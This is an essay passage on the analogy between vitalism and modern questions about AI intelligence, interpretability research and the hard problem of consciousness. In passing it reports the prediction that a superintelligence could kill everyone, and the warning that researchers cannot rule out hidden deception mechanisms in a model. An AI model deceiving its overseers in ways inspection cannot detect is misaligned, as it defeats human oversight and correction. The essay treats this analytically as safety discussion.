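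By late 2026, trained models could finish programming jobs that take a skilled person a full day, and they had proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. But *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes AI as superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and argues against measuring it on a single scale. Whether people have built "intelligence" therefore depends on which abilities the word covers, but they have built machines that do much of what it used to describe.

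This is strong evidence that intelligence, in the sense of what a mind can do, needs no special ingredient. Whether a model experiences anything is a separate question. An opponent could argue that the ingredient may have come from the human-written text that language models learn from, much like the old objection to Wöhler's urea that something organic might have survived in the animal horn he used. But anything a text file can carry is information, which involves nothing beyond ordinary physics. The opponent would then have to claim that only humans can originate this information, and the new theorems make that hard to defend.

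The parable has held up less well. *The world where LLMs are possible* (2023) points out that Yudkowsky's list of foolish remedies includes a machine that learns the relations between things by reading the Web, and that this approach worked. The essay argues that arithmetic was a misleading stand-in for intelligence. Reading is a strange way to learn to add, because language is not part of arithmetic, but a machine that masters language and learning from examples is already partway to intelligence, because both are parts of it. The essay suggests that Yudkowsky expected intelligence to have a simple core, as addition does. If it did, looking for that core first would have been good advice.

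### How much researchers can explain

Yudkowsky has since built an argument around the gap between making AI and understanding it. In 2025, he and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A Lawfare review quotes their description of AI systems as "grown, not crafted" and their prediction that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would kill everyone on Earth. On the book's website, they add that AIs run as code on computers but are unlike software that people write by hand. The prediction assumes that companies can build a superhuman mind without understanding it.

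Interpretability researchers try to explain how these grown systems produce their outputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, where most of them worked. A single unit in such a network is hard to interpret because it tends to take part in many unrelated jobs, so the researchers trained a more readable network to imitate part of the model. This network has 30 million components, called features, many of which respond to a recognisable idea such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features influenced which others, then tested their account by altering the corresponding activity in the original model.

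Researchers gave a language model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found that the model had first identified the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin, though it also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the model's internal features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

The researchers also looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the total is near 92. Another uses a memorised table of single digits to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The same 6-and-9 feature was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helped to predict the year 1995 (the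 volume number plus 1959 gives the year). Yudkowsky's imaginary advocate of neural networks was therefore right that training would produce a machine that adds by a method nobody had designed, but wrong that its makers would never learn anything about how it works.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight, by their own judgement, for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, understanding the traces took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Barez and colleagues report that such methods still explained only a fraction of model behaviour in late 2026. Training this kind of readable substitute for a model with nine billion adjustable numbers can take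 thousands of hours of processor time, and they consider the largest models out of reach.

Language models may be explainable despite these figures, because an explanation doesn't have to be a list of rules. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that human-readable rules can never fully capture the abilities that make language models valuable. Programmers built expert systems out of such rules forty years ago, and if rules had been enough, nobody would have needed language models. That history is right, but it shows that people could not write down the rules they were following, not that the models can't be explained. Biologists have no such list for how an embryo develops, yet they can explain a good deal of it by tracing signals between cells.

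Explanations in interpretability have also improved over time. Barez and colleagues describe a series of attempts to work out how small networks learn group operations, a family of mathematical rules for combining things. One team proposed an account in 2023. Another argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered an alternative. In 2025 a third team found gaps in both accounts and gave a broader one that covers them. This is ordinary scientific progress, although the networks are far smaller than commercial ones.

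Readers of *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* had already suggested that intelligence might be explainable but have no simple key. One wrote that not every problem has to yield to insight. Another said that some systems are just a mass of details that have to be learned. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist and whether anyone will find them soon are separate questions. Life turned out to involve both compact ideas and a mass of details. Natural selection and the copying of DNA are compact ideas, but JCVI's stripped-down bacterium still had 149 genes that nobody could explain. Lindsey and colleagues expect the same mixture in language models, where a simple training procedure has produced intricate mechanisms. The precedent of life therefore gives some reason to expect explanations of intelligence, but they will probably come slowly and piecemeal rather than from a single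 insight such as how to carry in addition.

### Whether explanation has to come first

Trained models are made of ordinary matter and can reason, as mechanists would expect, which supports the precedent. But people built them without being able to say how they reason. This counts against Yudkowsky's version of the precedent, because it shows that people can build intelligence before they can explain it.

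The chemists' experience should have suggested that people can make something without understanding it. Wöhler made urea without knowing how an animal makes it. The parallel with AI isn't exact, because he could analyse his product and compare it with the natural one, whereas AI developers can read every number in a model without knowing what most of them do. Plant and animal breeders are a closer match, since they shaped organisms by selection for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, therefore overstated the case when he called AI developers' lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", in a 2025 passage that *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes.

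Yudkowsky's defenders can point out that training needs vast amounts of data and computing power because it proceeds without insight. That fits what he wrote in December 2008, but it doesn't justify his unqualified 2007 statement that an idea won't work until you know it will.

None of this refutes the claim that people must understand a superintelligence before they can build it *safely*. Breeders and brewers could work by trial and error because they could see a failure and throw it away. Yudkowsky thinks that people would get no second attempt with a superintelligence. Interpretability can't yet remove that worry, because Barez and colleagues warn that researchers who find no mechanism for deception in the part of a model they examined can't conclude that the model has none. The history of vitalism doesn't show whether the worry is justified, because no synthesis in it carried a comparable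 risk.

### What one success can show

Whatever the evidence from AI, a critic can object that explaining life doesn't show that science can explain every mystery. The usual reply is that the precedent is only meant to remove a reason for pessimism, the feeling that something is too strange for science to explain.

For illustration, suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent credence that intelligence is inexplicable, and is certain that an inexplicable thing would seem beyond science. If they think only 5 per cent of explicable things ever seem that way, the feeling of mystery multiplies the odds of inexplicability by 20 and raises their credence to about 69 per cent. Then they learn how life looked to Kelvin, and decide that perhaps half of explicable things seem beyond science at some stage. The feeling now only doubles the original odds, and their credence is about 18 per cent.

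It is still above the 10 per cent they started with. To go lower, they would need evidence that mysteries generally get solved, and a list of famous successes is poor evidence because it omits the unsolved cases. Yudkowsky's list of stars, chemistry and life has this problem, since he chose things scientists had already explained.

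## Does consciousness fit the pattern of life?

The argument about intelligence was based on what minds can do. Someone who accepts it can still ask whether a mind feels anything, and doubt that the history of vitalism helps answer that question. Philosophers have argued about whether it does since the 1990s, and much of their disagreement is about what vitalists doubted.

### The hard problem

When someone looks at a ripe tomato, light reaches the retina, the visual system distinguishes it from other light, and the person can pick the tomato out of a bowl of green ones and report that it is red. Each of these steps is a function, and scientists explain a function by finding a mechanism that performs it. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers called explaining such functions the easy problems. He expected scientists to solve them all eventually,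 though he thought the details might take a century or two. The hard problem is why experience accompanies the functions at all. The tomato looks red to the person, and Chalmers asked why the processing doesn't go on "in the dark", without any experience.

A complete account of the person's nervous system would let a scientist deduce that they will say "red", but not that red looks the way it does to them, or that it looks like anything to them. In 1983 the philosopher Joseph Levine named this missing step the explanatory gap.

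Chalmers argued that new discoveries about the brain would not fill the gap. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had proposed that consciousness depends on brain activity that oscillates in step, 35 to 75 times a second. Such activity might bind the brain's separate information about the tomato's colour and shape. Chalmers wrote that this would explain the binding, but not why anyone experiences the result. He objected to quantum theories of consciousness for the same reason, and suspected that people like them because consciousness and quantum mechanics are both mysterious. He proposed treating experience as a fundamental feature of the world, as physicists treat mass and charge, and looking for laws that connect it with physical processes.

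To a reader of Yudkowsky's essay, this sounds a lot like a vital principle.

### Dennett's imaginary vitalist

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness* (1996), argued that Chalmers was making a mistake that a vitalist could have made about life. His argument has four steps:

1. Imagine a vitalist who grants that biologists can explain reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair, but insists that they haven't explained life itself. This vitalist claims to be able to imagine something that does all these things without being alive.
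2. The vitalist is wrong. Being alive is nothing over and above doing such things, so nobody can really imagine what the vitalist describes.
3. Chalmers reasons in the same way when he grants that scientists can explain the functions of consciousness but insists that experience remains.
4. Unless he can show a relevant difference between the two cases, nobody should accept his reasoning either.

Life is one case in which "you have explained everything it does, but not the thing itself" is a bad argument. This doesn't prove that experience consists of functions, but Chalmers has to show why the same argument is a good one for experience.

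Chalmers had already argued in 1995 that the case of consciousness differs from that of life. Vitalists proposed a vital spirit because they doubted that physical mechanisms could perform life's functions. Once biologists found mechanisms that could, they no longer needed the spirit to explain life. But nobody proposed experience to explain something else. It is one of the things that need explaining, so scientists can't discard it when a better theory comes along.

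Dennett answered that the functions are what make people wonder about consciousness, whether they realise it or not. He listed what impressed him about his own consciousness: delight and dismay, foreboding, an inability to hold more than a few things in mind at once, and how a memory of a loved one's death could move him to tears. He counted all of these as functions or dispositions to perform them. Without them, he wrote, "there is nothing left for you to wonder about". He compared Chalmers's proposal to "cutism", an invented theory that cuteness is a fundamental property of physics because anyone can see that some things are cute.

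Dennett added that cutism is even weaker than vitalism, because vitalists had reproduction, metabolism and self-repair for their special ingredient to explain. He thought nobody would have taken them seriously otherwise. With this remark Dennett concedes most of the history to Chalmers, because if real vitalists were trying to explain those functions, only the imaginary vitalist reasoned as Chalmers does.

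Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), wrote that it was no accident that Dennett's vitalist was imaginary. He also found Dennett's list incomplete. When he looked inward, he mostly noticed the visual field itself and the experience of emotion, rather than anything they made him do. He argued that even if experience would vanish along with the functions, that would not make them the same thing. Taking away a colour's hue might leave nothing worth noticing, but a colour is not just hue, because it also has brightness and saturation.

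The hue comparison is sound, but it doesn't show that there is more to experience than functions. Chalmers admitted that his arguments assume people are conscious in a sense that goes beyond functions, which Dennett denied. Chalmers appealed instead to the burden of proof, writing that in informal surveys most people thought something besides functions needed explaining, even at Tufts, Dennett's own university. If he was right about the vitalists, their failure is not much of a reason to distrust this impression, though people often cite it as a warning against such impressions. In his account, the vitalists were wrong about what could perform life's functions, not about which facts about life needed explaining.

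### What real vitalists doubted

The vitalists in this history mostly fit Chalmers's description. Kelvin wanted a vital principle to direct particles, Liebig a vital force to regulate digestion, and Driesch an entelechy to steer the growth of an embryo. The philosopher Brian Garrett nevertheless defends Dennett's comparison in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness* (2006) and concludes that scepticism is in order. The history would support Dennett most directly if some vitalists had thought life would stay unexplained even after someone had explained everything living things do.

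The English botanist Nehemiah Grew came close in *Cosmologia Sacra* (1701), where he argued that skilful construction cannot make matter alive, since the parts of a watch are no more alive assembled than in a heap. But a watch doesn't grow or reproduce, so the example doesn't show what Grew would have thought of a machine that did both.

The emergentists of the early twentieth century are another possible case. Garrett describes them in a chapter of Normandin and Wolfe's collection *Vitalism and the Scientific Image in Post-Enlightenment Life Science, 1800–2010* (2013). They wanted a position between vitalism and mechanism, on which life arises from the body's physical organisation but has new properties that nobody could predict from that organisation. They also wanted these properties to affect what the body does. Chalmers uses "function" for any causal role in producing behaviour, so the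 emergentists were still largely talking about functions. Few if any vitalists seem to have shared the complaint of Dennett's imaginary vitalist.

History also poses a problem for Yudkowsky's suggestion that consciousness seems special because people forget how sensible vitalism once sounded. A reader of the 2007 essay objected that many philosophers had found consciousness mysterious, but not life, long before scientists rejected vitalism.

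In the seventeenth century René Descartes treated living bodies as machines and, according to Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, identified the relation between mind and matter as the fundamental problem. Bechtel and Richardson's *Vitalism* (1998) describes how vitalism then developed in opposition to the mechanical view of nature that Descartes had promoted. According to Garrett's chapter in Normandin and Wolfe, many materialists in early twentieth-century biology conceded that the mind was an entirely separate problem. These biologists were arguing with vitalists of their own time, so they can hardly have forgotten that vitalism had intelligent defenders.

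Descartes helps Chalmers less than he first appears to, though. He denied that a machine could have a mind partly because he thought no machine could reply sensibly to whatever people said to it. He was doubting that a machine could perform a function, and language models now perform it. Part of what made the mind mysterious to Descartes has therefore been resolved, as the mystery of life was, but the question about experience has not.

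### Digestion and pain

The philosopher John Searle used vitalism as a reason for patience. He couldn't use Dennett's argument, because he accepted that experience is real and needs an explanation beyond an account of behaviour. In a 1996 lecture that LaPorte quotes, Searle said "we've been in this situation before in the history of science". People once could not see how chemistry could account for life, but biologists learned so much about the mechanisms that it became hard even to see why life had been puzzling. He expected the same to happen as neuroscientists learned how nerve cells cause feelings.

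LaPorte thinks the comparison fails, and he uses digestion to explain why. Digestion is the process of breaking food down into chemicals that the body can absorb and use. Suppose the laws of chemistry imply that, under certain conditions, a substance in food reacts with the stomach's fluids to form something that cells can use. Anyone who accepts those laws and agrees that a stomach meets the conditions has to accept that digestion takes place there. If a stomach met the conditions but produced a different reaction, the chemistry would be wrong.

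Pain seems different. LaPorte uses a stock philosophical example in which pain always occurs when nerve fibres called C-fibres fire, though he notes that the science is out of date. He imagines a war victim with brain damage whose C-fibres still fire, but who experiences the taste of beer instead of pain. Scientists would have to give up the rule that links C-fibres with pain, but they wouldn't necessarily have to change any law about how nerves behave, because nothing in the physical description of the fibres guaranteed pain.

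This example doesn't show that pain fails to follow from the physical facts. The victim has brain damage, so a materialist can say that the experience changed because something else in the brain changed, just as a stomach can stop digesting because an enzyme is missing. LaPorte would need two physically identical brains, only one of them in pain. The general point still stands, because nobody can yet derive the pain from a description of the whole brain either, but it then depends on whether two such brains are possible.

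LaPorte's stronger point is that the vitalists who attributed consciousness to an immaterial spirit never received a mechanical answer. L. R. Wheeler was still using consciousness as a main argument for vitalism in 1939. LaPorte says that if biologists had answered Wheeler, Searle wouldn't have needed a precedent, because his own question would already be answered. Instead, biologists stopped discussing the question, and philosophers continued the debate under the name of dualism. The word "vitalism" came to refer only to the claims that people had refuted or dropped, which makes its defeat look more complete than it was. Kelvin's view that free will is a miracle is one of the unanswered claims.

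Searle's view still has some support. Driesch thought he had shown that no machine could do what a sea-urchin embryo does. This counts against LaPorte's view that the scientific disputes over vitalism were about which mechanisms happen to exist, and that nobody doubted more knowledge of mechanisms could settle them. Driesch's argument failed because it relied on a false assumption about cell division, and Chalmers's argument that no physical account could explain experience may contain a similar hidden assumption. Driesch's example is a reason to look for one, but it doesn't help identify it.

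### Yudkowsky on zombies

LaPorte's argument needs a pair of brains like the one in an old philosophical thought experiment about zombies, creatures physically identical to people but with no experience at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers think zombies are at least conceivable, and that if they are possible, physicalism (the view that everything is physical) seems to be false. Dennett's vitalist makes the matching claim about life, that something could do everything a living thing does without being alive. Few people find that claim coherent, but whether zombies are coherent is much more controversial, and philosophers also dispute whether everything conceivable is possible.

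Yudkowsky attacked the idea in *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008). A person's zombie twin moves its lips exactly as the person does, because its atoms obey the same laws. It therefore also says that it is conscious, and if the person is a philosopher, it writes the same papers about the hard problem. Those papers have the same physical causes in both worlds. If experience adds nothing to those causes, then it isn't why philosophers write about experience, and they are right about having it only by an extraordinary coincidence. Yudkowsky found this unbelievable and concluded that whatever makes people talk about consciousness must be part of the physical world.

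Garrett's chapter in Normandin and Wolfe sets out a version of this worry that thinkers already recognised in the late nineteenth century, before the zombie argument. If every physical event has a complete physical cause, and no event has more than one complete cause, then a mind or vital principle that isn't physical causes no physical events. William James compared consciousness, on this view, to a melody that floats from a harp string without affecting its vibrations. Vitalists could avoid the conclusion by claiming that their principle moved matter, but then biologists could look for the movement and fail to find it.

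Chalmers replied to Yudkowsky in the comments on the post. He said that the argument counts against epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no effects, but that he does not hold this view, even though he thinks zombies are logically possible. Experience might act on matter, or it might be the inner nature of the matter whose behaviour physicists describe. The first option brings back a claim about how particles move, much like Kelvin's. The second avoids this but makes no prediction that would distinguish it from ordinary physics. In 1995 Chalmers had written that physical laws seem to form a closed system and that his new laws would not interfere with it. Yudkowsky's objection applies directly to this position, unless experience is part of what the physical laws describe.

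His argument doesn't explain why red looks like anything, but it does raise the question of why people say there is a hard problem, which everyone in the dispute should want answered. Talking and writing are functions, so by Chalmers's own standard this is one of the easy problems. Someone who solved it without mentioning experience would seriously challenge Chalmers, because his reasons for believing in the hard problem would then need an explanation that did not depend on his being right.

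### How people use the comparison now

*no ghost in the machine*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, uses the precedent of life to argue that consciousness is one more research programme for natural science. It holds that no hard problem will turn out to exist, though people's belief in one will need explaining, and that there may be no further facts about which things are "truly" conscious. Viruses, for example, reproduce only inside cells and have no metabolism of their own, and a biologist who knows this can decline to say whether they are alive without missing any fact about them. The essay predicts that researchers will likewise solve some questions about machine consciousness and dissolve others. But the comparison with life holds only if functions are all there is to explain about consciousness, as Dennett held, and the defeat of vitalism doesn't establish that.

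The neuroscientist Anil Seth uses the comparison more modestly. In *Being You* (2021), he says biologists made progress by explaining the properties of living things one at a time instead of looking for the spark of life. He recommends that neuroscientists do the same with features of experience, such as how seeing an object differs from feeling an emotion, and he hopes that the hard problem will fade as they succeed. Writers who start from this precedent can still expect very different things of machines. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism, which would make conscious computers unlikely.

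Seth's programme would be worthwhile even if Chalmers were right. Chalmers thought that an account of how the visual system tells colours apart could explain relations among colour experiences, such as why red looks more like orange than like green. He denied only that it would explain why we experience colours at all.
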